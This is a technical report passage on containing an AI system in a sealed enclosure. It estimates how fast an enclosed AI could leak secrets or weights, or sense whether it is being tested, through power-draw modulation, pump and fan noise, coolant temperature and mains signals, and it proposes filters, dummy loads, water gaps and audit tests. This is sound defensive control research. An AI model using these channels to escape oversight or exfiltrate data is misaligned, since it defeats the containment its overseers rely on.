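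Operators also have to act on what they detect. The guide in *The Rainbow Books* warns that a sender can encrypt a message before leaking it, so auditors generally cannot tell what was leaked, or even whether a suspicious pattern was information or noise. An operator who sees an odd ripple in the power draw may hesitate to stop an expensive run. If the operator takes an hour to decide, a channel at 5 kbit/s will have carried 18 million bits, or over a thousand pages of text.

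For an AI enclosure, we would therefore give no credit for deterrence, but we would give credit for an alarm that cuts the power automatically, because it limits a leak to the leak rate multiplied by the time the alarm takes to act. To protect a 256-bit secret from a leak of 5 kbit/s, the alarm would have to act in under a twentieth of a second.

### Information coming in

Information entering the enclosure needs a separate limit from information leaving it, because it does different harm. At 5 kbit/s, smuggling an undeclared 70-billion-parameter model into a data centre takes as long as smuggling one out. But an AI system could learn from a single inbound bit whether it is in a test or whether its last message arrived. In Cohen's room, even a little outside information would undermine the argument that nothing beyond the door can affect the AI's reward.

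Capping the rate of the intended inbound channel does little good, because operators have to send in questions and files, and the content matters more than the rate. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a physically separate staging area until automatic screening clears it, with people reviewing whatever the screening flags. They admit that the best available methods for spotting hostile content are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. Where the test allows it, loading everything before the run starts and then closing the link is safer.

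An inbound link can also leak outwards. A computer that receives a file normally sends back an acknowledgement, and it can encode a message in the timing of that reply. Moskowitz and Kang describe a device called the pump, which stores each incoming message and sends the acknowledgement itself, after a partly random delay based on the receiver's recent average response time. This weakens the signal without slowing normal traffic much. A data diode pointing inwards removes the reply, but the operator then can't tell from the link whether the file arrived.

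Unintended channels can also carry signals inwards. Someone outside could vary the mains voltage or the coolant temperature, and most computers contain sensors that would detect the change. The designer can cap the power available to a sender inside the enclosure but not to one outside, so a filter that keeps outgoing signals under the limit may still let a strong incoming signal through.

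## The power supply: what it carries and how to narrow it

Anyone who can measure the current in a computer's power cable can learn something about what the computer is doing. Chips compute by switching transistors, and each switch charges or discharges a tiny capacitance. The power this takes is roughly

P = αCV²f

where C is the chip's total capacitance, V its voltage, f its clock frequency, and α the share of the capacitance that switches in each clock cycle. Multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what an AI accelerator does, keeps α high. When the chip waits for data, α falls and so does the power.

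The power supply holds its output voltage steady, so it must draw more current from the mains whenever the chip does. Its capacitors weaken the fastest changes, but a change that lasts a tenth of a second appears almost in full in the cable outside the enclosure.

Training makes these changes especially large. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* that thousands of accelerators compute in step at close to their rated power, then drop towards idle while they exchange results. In the job the researchers measured, most of the variation in power was at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Running a finished model produces a less regular pattern. According to *From Servers to Sites* (2026), the accelerators shift rapidly between reading prompts (which takes the most power), writing answers (which takes less) and idling.

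An outsider can tell these patterns apart. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cable of one H200 accelerator and took five-second recordings. Their software distinguished between training a model, running one and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, on models that were new to it. Most of the AI signal lay below about 20 kHz.

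A much slower meter may be enough for a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which a meter taking two readings a second at a data centre's input detected at least 96 per cent of ordinary training runs, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The paper had no measurements from a real data centre to check this against. Both papers aim to help inspectors infer computing activity from the power cable, whereas an enclosure's designer wants to stop anyone doing so.

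### How fast a power cable can leak

Those leaks are accidental, but a program that signals on purpose can do more. The standard demonstration is *PowerHammer* (2018), which used stock computers, ordinary software without administrator rights, and a clamp-on current sensor connected to a laptop.

| Where the sensor was | Computer | Rate | Wrong bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the computer's own cable | Desktop PC | 1,000 bit/s | None |
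| On the computer's own cable | Server | 100 bit/s | None |
| On the computer's own cable | Server | 500 bit/s | 26% |
| On the computer's own cable | Raspberry Pi, a very small computer | 10 bit/s | 4.8% |
| At the building's electrical panel | Desktop PC | 3 bit/s | None |
| At the building's electrical panel | Desktop PC | 10 bit/s | 4.2% |

The rates fall at the panel because every other appliance in the building adds noise. A long cable run gives almost no protection, since indoor wiring weakens such signals by only about 10 dB per kilometre. Running the program in a virtual machine restricted the frequencies it could use but did not stop it from sending signals.

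A designer should treat 1,000 bit/s as a rate already achieved and leave a margin above it. The desktop's signal was only about 20 milliamps, while a rack of 72 accelerators can vary its draw by tens of kilowatts. None of these experiments measured how fast such a rack could send data.

A hidden power-line modem could reach the several megabits per second that MIRI assumes, thousands of times faster than software can send. Inspecting the power supplies before sealing the enclosure removes this faster sender, so it is more useful than many decibels of filtering.

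### Filters

A low-pass filter, which lets only slow changes in current through, is usually the first thing to fit. It combines coils, which resist rapid changes, with capacitors, which give those changes an easier path to earth.

Most computers already contain a filter, but its purpose is to prevent radio interference. The US rules that *PowerHammer* cites cover conducted noise from 450 kHz to 30 MHz, while the experiment's signals were all below 24 kHz. A power supply can therefore meet the rules and still let those signals out.

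Stricter filters exist under the name TEMPEST, a US National Security Agency codename for both leaks through stray signals and the protections against them. In 1951 the CIA found that it could recover the plain text from a cipher machine by tapping its line a quarter of a mile away, and engineers then developed filters for signal and power lines.

Even these filters have to pass the mains current. According to MIRI, a filter that doesn't waste much power has to let through frequencies up to at least ten times that of the mains, and commercial TEMPEST-grade filters typically pass a band some kilohertz wide. For a band of 10 kHz, the capacity formula gives:

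- 10 kbit/s per cable if signal and noise are equally strong (0 dB)
- about 67 kbit/s per cable if the signal is a hundred times stronger (20 dB)

MIRI counts 64 power cables for eight racks. If the rack case has eight of them, filters alone would leave a ceiling of 80 to 530 kbit/s. That is far above even the few kilobits per second MIRI would tolerate, although a real sender using only software would fall far short of that ceiling.

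Filters remove almost none of the trace that slow changes in workload leave in the supply current. If the computer alternates between heavy and light work once a second, the 60 Hz mains current grows and shrinks once a second. This is mathematically the same as adding weaker currents at 59 and 61 Hz, and no practical filter can remove those while letting the 60 Hz current through.

The price is uncertain because manufacturers mostly build these filters by hand, to order. MIRI estimates that its entire set of defences would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks, and expects filters to be one of the largest expenses.

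### Added noise with a monitor

A noise source on the cable can mask what the filter lets through. Used alone, it gives the sender a reason to transmit more strongly, so MIRI pairs it with a sensor that receives an exact copy of the noise and subtracts it. The sensor then measures the signal without the noise, while an outsider receives the two together. To avoid detection, the sender has to keep the signal too weak for the sensor to pick up, which makes it far weaker than the noise that reaches the outsider.

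MIRI estimates that this would reduce capacity to tens of bits per second per cable. Holding a 10 kHz band to 30 bit/s requires noise about 480 times as powerful as the signal, or 27 dB above it. Ordinary radios have reduced known noise by 39 dB by subtracting it, which suggests the margin is achievable, but nobody has yet shown this on a high-voltage power cable. Eight cables at 30 bit/s would still give the rack a total of 240 bit/s.

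The noise also has to be unpredictable to the enclosed computer, so its source should share no clock, memory or software with it.

This method suits weak, fast signals but is impractical against the large, slow swings in an AI rack's power draw. Suppose the rack can vary its draw by 30 per cent, or 39 kW. Noise 480 times as powerful as that signal would require random swings about 22 times as large, or more than 800 kW. The rack's own swings must therefore be reduced before adding noise is useful.

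### Converters and motor-generators

A double-conversion uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a type common in data centres, turns mains current into direct current and then makes new alternating current from it. The computer is no longer connected directly to the mains, so fast signals have to pass through two sets of electronics and the capacitors between them.

The converter still has to draw as much energy as it delivers. Its capacitors hold enough for a fraction of a second, and the batteries behind them normally supply power only during a power cut. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) points out that conventional UPS systems are not designed to smooth changes in a rack's draw that last for seconds. In the rack case, a converter with a typical efficiency of 95 per cent would also add about 7 kW of heat.

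A motor-generator set makes the separation mechanical. Mains current drives a motor, which turns a shaft connected to a generator that feeds the computer. If part of the shaft is insulating, no current can cross it. A flywheel on the shaft also covers short rises in demand by slowing slightly. To supply 39 kW for 10 seconds while losing only 5 per cent of its speed, it would have to store about 4 million joules.

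Over longer periods, the motor draws more power whenever the generator supplies more. If the set removed all variations faster than 1 Hz and the remaining signal stood 40 dB above the noise, the channel could still carry about 13 bit/s, enough to send a 256-bit key in 20 seconds. The set also needs regular maintenance, and its vibration must not reach the enclosure's walls.

### Storing energy inside

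A battery or bank of capacitors inside the enclosure can supply the swings while the cable delivers something close to the average. For the rack case, covering a 30 per cent swing for 10 seconds takes

39,000 W × 10 s = 390,000 J

or about 0.4 megajoules. This is only 0.11 kilowatt-hours, which a lithium-ion battery weighing less than a kilogram could hold. Such a small battery could not deliver 39 kW, however, so the power it must deliver determines its size. Jensen and colleagues ran into this with their prototype, whose battery uses less than 1 per cent of its capacity.

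Longer swings need much more storage. Hiding an hour-long drop of 30 per cent in power draw takes 39 kilowatt-hours, or roughly 260 kg of battery. A sender who can wait will change the draw too slowly for the battery to hide.

Replacing used batteries with charged ones removes the need for a power cable. As calculated earlier, a day's supply of batteries for the rack weighs about 21 tonnes. The batteries hold about 3.1 megawatt-hours, and an outsider can learn from the power supply only how much of that the rack used. This is one number a day, which carries about 10 bits if it is read to one part in a thousand.

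Over thirty days that comes to 300 bits, slightly more than a 256-bit key. An operator protecting such a key can prevent this leak by draining each battery to the same level through a resistor inside the enclosure before anyone removes it. The estimate of 10 bits also assumes that people see only the battery's total charge. If the battery has a hundred modules and the computer can drain them separately, people can read a hundred charge levels instead of one. Many battery packs also contain management chips with memory, which could hold far more than 10 bits, so the chips should have no data connection to the computer.

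### Holding the draw constant

A dummy load, which is a controllable heater, can burn whatever the computer does not use:

dummy load = fixed level − computer's draw

The total stays constant as long as the fixed level is above the computer's highest peak. Choukse and colleagues report that accelerators exceed their rated power for around 50 milliseconds at a time, so that peak can be above the rating. A small energy store can cover those overshoots.

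This costs little in the small case. A workstation that varies between 100 and 400 W would waste at most 300 W, and the room's cooling already has to handle 400 W from the computer. A rack that averages 110 kW and is held at 130 kW would waste 480 kilowatt-hours a day. Unlike a battery alone, this method can keep the draw constant indefinitely, and it also keeps the total heat steady.

The remaining capacity depends on how accurately the dummy load follows the computer. Suppose the error is 130 W, a thousandth of the rack's draw, and a sender can control all of it within a 10 Hz band. Random variation of about 1.6 kW in the dummy load would then limit the capacity to 0.1 bit/s. That is far below the 3,600 bit/s that the earlier ten-year example allowed for model weights, but a thousand times too fast for a key that has to stay secret for thirty days.

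The heater needs its own controller and its own current sensor. If the enclosed computer controls the heater, the heater becomes a transmitter.

### Does equipment that protects the grid hide the workload?

Since 2025, data centre operators have been buying similar equipment for a different reason. The power draw of a large training job can swing by tens of megawatts as its processors work in step, at frequencies close to the natural frequencies of turbine shafts and long transmission lines. Power stations cannot follow such swings. NVIDIA says that power stations can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

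Choukse and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, compare three remedies:

- **Extra software work.** A program called Firefly gives the accelerators useless calculations whenever their activity drops. It slowed the main job by less than 5 per cent.
- **A power floor in the chip.** The GB200 accelerator can hold its own draw above a set minimum, up to 90 per cent of its rated power. In a simulation of a real training job, this used 10.5 per cent more energy.
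- **Energy storage in the rack.** This wastes the least energy and meets the strictest limits, but needs extra hardware and space.

Software on the enclosed computer can stop or alter the first of these. The chip's power floor is also a weak barrier, because developers can set it from within the computer. Even with the floor at its highest, the draw can still move within a range of at least 20 per cent, because of short peaks above the rated power. Choukse and colleagues would combine measures in the chip with storage in the rack, which makes sense for the grid but leaves part of the protection where an AI system might reach it.

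EasyRider, a design by Jensen and colleagues, sits entirely between the rack and the building's supply. It smooths changes faster than about 4 Hz with a passive filter and slower ones with a battery, without software. When the rack's draw changes suddenly, the draw from the grid takes about 30 seconds to catch up, changing by no more than 10 per cent of rated power per second. After a 39 kW step, the battery would supply the same 0.4 megajoules as in the calculation above. The parts for the 10 kW prototype cost about $3,500. At the same price per kilowatt, those for a 130 kW version would cost about $45,000, just over 1 per cent of the price of the rack.

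The battery begins to smooth power swings at 0.1/2π, or 0.016 Hz, about one cycle a minute. Above that, each tenfold increase in frequency makes the remaining swing ten times smaller. A 39 kW swing once a second would appear outside as about 0.6 kW, while a change spread over ten minutes would pass through almost unchanged.

If a sender can move the rack's power draw 15 per cent either way, and a receiver can measure it with an error of 0.1 per cent of rated power, the capacity formula gives about 58 bit/s below 4 Hz without EasyRider and about 9 bit/s with it. That is a useful reduction, but a 256-bit key would still leak in half a minute.

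Accidental leaks shrink too, though perhaps not enough. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, fluctuations from the workload were about a thousand to ten thousand times as powerful as the meter's own noise. EasyRider would weaken a 1 Hz signal by a factor of about 4,000, which would bring the rhythm of training close to the noise of that meter. The meter had an error of about half a per cent, and a better one might well detect the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues say that an energy store large enough to flatten the load entirely would erase the signature, but they did not model one.

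Equipment built for the grid smooths out fast changes in a data centre's power draw but leaves slow ones visible. Grid operators don't mind if a data centre draws more on Tuesday than on Monday, and their limits weren't meant to hide when a job starts, how long it runs or how heavily it loads the hardware. A designer can still buy a rack smoother as a starting point, put it inside the enclosure, and add a dummy load to deal with slow changes. Records of the charge in the smoother's battery also have to stay inside, because they contain the variations that the battery removed from the cable.

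Doing this in hardware is much more efficient than doing it in the training program. The methods Gargiulo and Kulp tested for disguising training as ordinary use slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent, and most still failed against a detector trained to account for such disguises.

### What comes in with the mains

The mains also brings information into the enclosure. Its frequency is 60 Hz in North America and 50 Hz in Europe, so a computer that can measure the frequency can partly infer its own location. The frequency also varies slightly as supply and demand change. In the United States it should stay between 59.9 and 60.1 Hz, according to Jensen and colleagues. This pattern of variation is the same at every socket on a grid, and forensic examiners date audio recordings by the mains hum in them.

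An enclosed AI system would need a reference record to date the pattern so precisely, and it won't have one for the days after its training ended. It could still learn something from regular changes in the grid's frequency. In continental Europe, for instance, the frequency tends to jump on the hour, when power stations change their schedules. If the jumps don't match the clock the system has been given, it could infer that the clock is false, and perhaps that it is in a test.

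Someone outside could send signals into the enclosure by varying the mains voltage within its permitted range, which for US households is 114 to 126 V. Setting the voltage to one of two levels each second would carry one bit per second, or 3,600 bits an hour. Interrupting the power is cruder, but even a single interruption could be an agreed signal.

Many power supplies report their input voltage to the computer, and some UPS units report frequency. Removing those data connections is the cheapest defence. A double-conversion supply or motor-generator set gives further protection by producing a new voltage and frequency inside the enclosure, if it takes its timing from its own clock rather than the mains. Some converters synchronise with the mains by default so that they can switch back to it if they fail.

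A battery covers short interruptions. For longer ones, the safest rule is that the computer shuts down once the battery runs low and stays off until people have inspected the enclosure and reset its clock. An outsider can then send only one bit by cutting the power.

### How it fails, and how to test it

Even a good filter achieves very little if other wires enter the enclosure unfiltered. High-power racks usually have two feeds so that they keep running if one fails, and a contractor may filter the main feed and forget the backup. Lighting, door locks and smoke detectors may bring in further cables.

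The earth conductor is even easier to miss, since it normally carries no current. The capacitors in a power filter divert fast signals from the other wires to earth, so an unfiltered earth conductor can carry those signals out of the enclosure. It can't be removed, because it protects people from electric shock. The usual solution is to bond the filter's case to the enclosure's metal wall where the cable enters, and to fit the earth conductor with a filter that the electrical code allows.

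Other faults appear only in certain conditions. A double-conversion UPS may have an economy mode or a maintenance bypass that connects the computer straight to the mains. Filter coils lose some of their effect at high current, so a filter that passed a bench test may perform worse with the rack at full load. An energy store stops smoothing the power draw when it is full or empty. Without correction, the battery in the EasyRider prototype drifted from half full to about 62 per cent in a few hours. A program that controlled the workload could try to push the battery to its limit. The enclosure should cut the power before the battery reaches that limit.

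An assessor can begin by listing every conductor that crosses the boundary and checking the list against the building. A current clamp around all the wires of one feed should read close to zero, because the current going in equals the current coming back. If it doesn't, some current is using another path, such as the earth conductor or a second feed.

Next, the assessor should run a program inside the enclosure that switches the computer between idle and full load, at intervals from milliseconds to hours, and measure every conductor outside. The slowest tests matter most because only they can exhaust the store. The assessor should use independent instruments, since Gargiulo and Kulp warn that software can falsify or replay an accelerator's own readings. These measurements let the assessor calculate the signal-to-noise ratio at each frequency and add up the capacity across frequencies.

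A further check is to train a classifier on recordings like those Gargiulo and Kulp published. If it can still tell AI training from other work by the current measured outside the enclosure, the power supply has failed the check. A pass is weaker evidence, because their probe cannot detect changes slower than 34 Hz, and a workload that looks featureless to a classifier may still carry a message that someone who knows the code can read. The assessor should repeat the test with a slow, accurate meter and a known pattern of bits, averaging the readings over as many hours as a real run would last, and then repeat it with each feed disconnected in turn.

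## Removing heat without carrying a signal

The dummy load that steadies a rack's power draw also steadies its heat output, but the cooling equipment can still carry signals. Water carries sound and voltage as well as heat, fan noise travels along ducts, and pumps are often run by a controller with a network connection.

These paths carry anywhere from less than a hundredth of a bit per second to millions of bits per second. Slowing temperature changes does not stop sound from travelling through a pipe, so the two kinds of signal need separate defences.

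### How much temperature can carry

Heat carried data very slowly in experiments with ordinary desktop PCs. *BitWhisper* (2015) sent no more than 8 bits an hour from one PC to another. With the two side by side, the receiving PC took three minutes to warm by 1 °C. Each extra centimetre between them added about 20 seconds, and beyond 40 cm the receiver detected nothing. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) lists a similar channel with a smartphone as the receiver. In the small case, keeping phones and other computers a metre or more from the machine blocks both channels.

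A liquid-cooled rack sends its heat out through a pipe, where an observer can measure it much more accurately. Water absorbs about 4,190 joules per kilogram for each degree it warms. If it warms by 10 °C on its way through the rack, the flow must be

130,000 W / (4,190 × 10) = 3.1 kg/s, or 3.1 litres a second

Suppose this water passes through a well-stirred 10 m³ tank before it leaves the enclosure. The tank mixes incoming water with water from the past hour or so, which smooths changes in temperature. Its time constant is the volume divided by the flow, about 3,200 seconds or 54 minutes. After a sudden change in load, the temperature of the outgoing water takes that long to complete 63 per cent of its response.

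Engineers call this a first-order filter. Its cut-off frequency f is 1/(2π × 3,200 s), or 0.00005 Hz, which is one cycle in about five and a half hours. Well above the cut-off, doubling the frequency of a swing halves its size at the outlet. If S is the signal-to-noise ratio without the tank, adding up the Shannon–Hartley capacity over all frequencies gives

C = f (π / ln 2) (√(1 + S) − 1)

For S = 1,000 this comes to 0.007 bits per second, or roughly 600 bits a day. The result depends on four assumptions:

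- The tank mixes completely. Warm water floats, so without a stirrer it can run across the top to the outlet and skip most of the tank.
- The flow never changes. If it does, the observer can read the flow as well as the temperature.
- The noise enters after the tank, for instance in the observer's thermometer, and is equally strong at every frequency.
- The sender's signal is also equally strong at every frequency. No real rack can do this with a limited amount of heat, so the formula is slightly generous to the sender.

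The value of S matters most. If the rack can vary its load by 15 per cent either way, the temperature of the water leaving it varies by 1.5 °C either way. S is then 1,000 for an observer who reads this temperature every five minutes with an error of about 0.05 °C. Better instruments raise S, and a hundredfold increase gives the observer about ten times as many bits.

At 600 bits a day, a 256-bit key would leak in about ten hours, while the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model would take over two million years. MIRI leaves temperature out of its defences because the channel is slow, which is reasonable if the limit is a few kilobits per second. To keep a key inside for thirty days, the designer would need a 700 m³ tank, about 70 times larger.

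Steadying the load is cheaper. If a dummy load holds the rack's heat to within 130 W, the water temperature changes by only 0.01 °C. The same observer could then extract about 5 bits a day through the 10 m³ tank, or 140 bits in thirty days, even if the sender used only the slowest changes.

Heat can also carry signals inwards. In *HVACKer*, Mirsky, Guri and Elovici (2017) used an air conditioner to send 40 bits an hour to an unmodified PC three metres away. A 134-bit message, long enough to include a new encryption key, took about three and a half hours. A second tank on the incoming water would slow such a signal down, though a sender who controlled a whole building's chillers could make the signal stronger.

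### Sound and voltage in the coolant

Sound travels well through steel and water, and engineers have used it to send data through walls they could not drill.

| Path | Rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Through 63.5 mm of steel | 17 Mbit/s | Measured |
| Through two steel walls with 88 mm of water between them | Several Mbit/s | Calculated from a measured channel |
| Through two 5 mm steel plates with 100 mm of fluid between them | 19 kbit/s | Measured |
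| Along a heated steel pipe | 10 kbit/s | Measured, with about one bit in a thousand wrong |
| Along 1.8 m of steel pipe | 2 kbit/s | Measured |
| Along 73 m of buried water pipe | 2.5 bit/s | Measured |
| Voltage through 2 m of treated water | Hundreds of kbit/s or more | One author's calculation |

For the second row, Chakraborty, Wilt and colleagues (2013), in *Estimating channel capacity and power transfer efficiency of a multi-layer acoustic-electric channel*, measured how the layers passed sound and then calculated how much data they could support. MIRI nevertheless describes the result as a demonstration at 4 Mbit/s, and a review, *Through-Metal-Wall Power Delivery and Data Transmission for Enclosed Sensors*, lists the same rate. In the measurements, the sound went straight across the water, whereas a leak from an enclosure would have to travel along the pipe.

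The figures for steel pipes come from Argonne National Laboratory, which wanted a way to communicate through the containment wall of a nuclear reactor. Heifetz (2020), in *Transmission of Information by Acoustic Communication along Metal Pathways in Nuclear Facilities*, chose a pipe that already passes through the concrete, in a tunnel sealed with steel plates at both ends. The laboratory sent images along pipes of that kind in bench tests. The slower of its two results appears in *Transmission of Images With Ultrasonic Elastic Shear Waves on a Metallic Pipe*, which covered bent pipes only in simulation. Heifetz, Shribak and colleagues (2021) emphasise that the method needs very little change to the existing pipework. A coolant pipe could therefore carry signals out of an enclosure even through a thick wall.

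Thicker metal may not stop a signal either. *Ultrasonic Modem* (2026), from the US national laboratory PNNL, reports using ultrasound to send power through up to 36 inches of stainless steel, and using that power to send data back.

Distance reduced the data rate in the water main that Fishta, Raviola and Fiori (2022) tested in *A Wireless Communication System for Urban Water Supply Networks*. The signal weakened above 120 Hz, and an echo arrived by a longer route around the network. But the paper cites losses of only 0.05 to 0.23 dB per metre for buried pipes, so a signal would lose less than 5 dB over 20 metres. *Wideband modeling of the acoustic water pipe channel* found that sound at up to 50 kHz travelled along a water pipe with very little loss. A coolant pipe a few metres long should probably carry far more than 2.5 bit/s.

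All of these senders used purpose-built transmitters, and a stock server has no ultrasonic transducer pressed against its coolant pipe. MIRI notes that such a part has no legitimate use in an AI server, so finding one is evidence of tampering. But every liquid-cooled rack needs a pump, and the pump's hum passes directly into the water. If software on the enclosed computer can change the pump's speed, it can use the pump to send data slowly, and inspectors won't flag the pump because it belongs there. Running the pump at a fixed speed prevents this.

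The listener may not need special equipment near the pipe, because, as MIRI points out, commercial instruments can turn an ordinary optical fibre into a vibration sensor kilometres long, sensitive to frequencies up to 50 kHz. Installers should therefore keep data fibres away from the coolant pipes outside the enclosure.

Sound can also travel inwards. In *AquaSonic*, Sheldon, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied underwater data centres like the one Microsoft tried off Orkney. According to the University of Florida (2024), the team disrupted hard drives from 20 feet away with sound chosen to make them vibrate. Sound-proof panels made the servers too hot, and noise cancellation was too cumbersome and expensive. Solid-state drives, which have no moving parts, would avoid this fault, but the panels show how easily sound insulation interferes with cooling.

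The voltage figure is the least certain in the table. MIRI considers a column of treated water 2 metres long and 1 cm² in cross-section, with a resistance of about 20 million ohms. It assumes a hidden transmitter of 10 millivolts and a usable band of 100 kHz. It estimates 1.5 Mbit/s and marks the figure as unverified, but its inputs give about 1.1 Mbit/s.

The 100 kHz band also looks too wide. It requires a stray capacitance of about 0.08 picofarads between the water and nearby earthed metal, which is very little for two metres of hose. With 8 picofarads, the band shrinks to 1 kHz and the same method gives about 18 kbit/s. This is still above MIRI's limit of a few kilobits per second, so the channel needs a defence even if the first estimate was sixty times too high.

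### Letting the water fall

MIRI's defence is to let the water fall through air inside a transparent plastic tank. Very little sound passes from water into air, and air doesn't conduct electricity at these voltages, so the gap interrupts both acoustic and electrical signals. An inspector can also look through the tank to check whether anybody has threaded a cable through the pipe. This may be the tank's most useful feature, because an optical fibre less than a millimetre thick could carry billions of bits per second.

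The water must break into drops, since a continuous stream would still conduct. A plate with small holes, like a shower head, makes thin streams that usually break up within a few tens of centimetres. The designer should check that they do so at full flow. The pipe that brings water back in needs its own gap.

As a second defence against voltage signals, MIRI would earth both the metal pipes and the water in the tank to the enclosure's wall, preferably at different points. If the stream fails to break up, most of the signal should still drain into the wall.

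Falling water loses pressure and absorbs oxygen. Restoring two bars of pressure at 3.1 litres a second takes roughly 1 kW of pumping power, which is small compared with the rack's 130 kW. Oxygen is a bigger problem because it corrodes metal and helps microbes grow, and the cooling channels on the chips are narrow enough to clog. A better arrangement keeps the rack's coolant in a sealed loop and uses a heat exchanger to pass the heat to a second loop, which contains the gaps.

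The heat exchanger cannot replace the gaps because it consists of thin metal plates with liquid on both sides, much like the layers that Chakraborty and colleagues found could carry megabits of data.

Falling doesn't hide the water's temperature. The 10 m³ tank can also catch the outgoing water and hide its temperature, though the tank weighs over ten tonnes when full.

A gap in the water doesn't block a signal if an unbroken metal pipe can carry vibration past it. The pipe needs a length of rubber hose on each side of the tank, and the tank should stand on vibration mounts. The rack also needs vibration mounts, and an air gap between it and neighbouring racks, because MIRI expects hidden devices to be able to signal through touching racks or the floor. A mount that resonates at 5 Hz passes about 1 per cent of a vibration at 50 Hz and much less at ultrasonic frequencies. Below about 7 Hz,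 the mount gives no protection and can make the vibration stronger.

### Fans and vents

A standard computer with no loudspeaker can still send a signal through the noise of its fans. *Fansmitter* (2016) reports sending up to 15 bits a minute from a desktop PC to a smartphone as far as eight metres away, in a workplace with ordinary background noise. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take about 17 minutes. Fans also leak information by accident, because they speed up as a server works harder. Islam, Yang and colleagues (2018) found that a customer in a shared data centre could use this noise to estimate when the other customers were drawing the most power.

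The simplest remedy is to run every fan at a fixed speed and remove its control wire. This makes a workstation slightly noisier and adds perhaps a few tens of watts to its power use.

An air duct is harder to secure because it is a hole in the wall that sound can pass through. MIRI quotes data rates of 800 kbit/s at 0.7 m and 180 kbit/s at 6 m for purpose-built ultrasonic devices in open air. A metal panel blocks ultrasound almost completely, by about 88 dB, but sound can bypass the panel through the duct. Each right-angle bend in the duct reduces the sound by 15 to 25 dB, and MIRI would require at least two bends.

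Bends in a duct are much less effective against fan noise than against ultrasound. Ultrasound at 40 kHz has a wavelength of under a centimetre and tends to hit the wall at a corner. A hum at 300 Hz has a wavelength of over a metre, so it passes around the corner with little loss. Lining the duct with sound-absorbing material weakens the hum, but running the fan at a constant speed removes the signal at its source.

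Even racks sold as liquid-cooled usually contain fans for parts such as network cards. If those parts gave off 15 per cent of a rack's heat, cooling them would take about 1.6 m³ of air a second, with the air warming by 10 °C. A radiator inside the enclosure can transfer that heat to the cooling water, so the same air recirculates and the enclosure needs no duct for it.

### Air, liquid or stored cold

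Water holds about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, which is the main reason to use it to cool the rack. The flow rates below assume that the coolant warms by 10 °C, and the ice figures assume an eight-hour session.

| Method | Rack case (130 kW) | Small case (500 W) | Channels opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside air | 11 m³/s, through a duct of about 2 m² | 41 litres/s | Temperature, fan noise, ultrasound and radio through the duct |
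| Liquid | 3.1 litres/s, through a pipe about 45 mm wide | 0.01 litres/s | Temperature, sound and voltage, hidden cable, pump controls |
| Stored cold (ice) | 11 tonnes | 43 kg | None through the cooling while the doors stay shut. Afterwards, the amount melted |

Ice opens the fewest channels and suits short sessions with a small machine. An outsider could weigh the remaining ice to work out how much heat the session produced, but the operator can prevent this by melting the rest before anyone removes it. For the rack, the tank already provides a smaller reserve of cooling. If the tank starts 10 °C below the highest temperature the rack can accept, the operator can close the outside valves and run the rack for 54 minutes using only that reserve.

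The small case may not need a cooling system. The sealed room described earlier has about 59 m² of walls, floor and ceiling. If outside air can reach all of it, 500 W will pass through 10 cm of bare concrete with the room only about 3 °C warmer than its surroundings. The concrete responds slowly, over about eight hours, so at S = 1,000 the temperature outside would reveal only about 70 bits a day. A vacuum around the room would block most of this heat flow. The rack would need a temperature difference of hundreds of degrees to lose its heat through the concrete.

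### What the building's heat shows

All this heat eventually leaves the building, and people with no access to the enclosure can measure it outside. A cooling tower that removed 130 kW entirely by evaporation would use about 190 litres of water an hour. An observer can use the water bill, a thermal camera pointed at the roof or the sound of the tower's fans to tell that something is running, roughly how much power it uses, and when a long job starts and stops.

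How much more an observer learns depends on what else is in the building. In a data centre drawing 10 MW, a 39 kW swing from one rack is 0.4 per cent of the total, and changes in the weather probably hide it. In a building that holds only the enclosure, the same swing is 30 per cent of the total.

Connecting the enclosure to a large shared chilled-water system therefore helps hide its heat, but it also gives everyone else on that system a pipe leading to the enclosure. The gaps in the water stop sound and voltage, but people elsewhere can still measure or change its temperature. Giving the enclosure a constant load and its own building avoids the problem.

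### Controllers and bypass valves

Cooling controllers are computers, and many are on a network. Mirsky and colleagues found that in 2015 anyone on the internet could reach 36,287 web portals for one brand of building-control system. They doubted that a firewall would be enough and recommended disconnecting the cooling system from the internet. Where that is impossible, they suggested recording room temperatures, because the temperature in a server room is normally so steady that a repeated rise and fall stands out. The enclosure's owner would have to keep those records as secret as the power logs.

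A safe layout uses two controllers with no wire between them. The one inside controls the rack's sealed loop using its own thermometers, takes no commands from the enclosed computer, and cuts the power if the rack overheats. The one outside supplies water at a fixed temperature and flow, whatever the rack is doing. If people outside need an alarm for leaks or overheating, a single switch contact is enough. The alarm should stay on until somebody resets it by hand, so that the computer can't send a message by setting it off repeatedly.

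Fixing the outer flow goes against the normal practice of slowing the pumps when the load falls to save electricity. But a flow meter shows a change in pump speed almost at once, whereas the tank delays changes in temperature. A controller that adjusted the outer flow to match the rack's load would therefore reveal most of what the tank was meant to hide.

Bypass valves cause similar trouble. Plumbers fit them so that water can go around a tank or heat exchanger during repairs, and some controllers open them automatically to hold a set temperature. If 5 per cent of the water skips the tank, a 1.5 °C swing at the rack causes a 0.075 °C swing outside within seconds, which is larger than the thermometer error assumed above. A pipe that bypasses the falling water is worse, because it restores the path for sound and voltage and could hide a cable.

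An assessor can look for such a path by taking the rack from idle to full load and recording the temperature and flow of the water outside. With a well-mixed 10 m³ tank, the temperature should complete only about 2 per cent of its eventual change in the first minute, and the flow should not change. The assessor should repeat the test in every controller mode, including maintenance and low load, because a valve that stays shut in normal running may open in those modes.

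## Vacuum gaps and metal shields: what each layer stops

Letting the coolant fall through air puts a gap in one pipe. Cohen's room applies the same idea to the whole enclosure, with vacuum, concrete and a metal cage on every side. No single layer stops everything, so the designer has to know what each one lets through.

| Carrier | Vacuum gap | Solid metal | Metal mesh | Heavy wall, such as concrete | Vibration mounts |
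|---|---|---|---|---|---|
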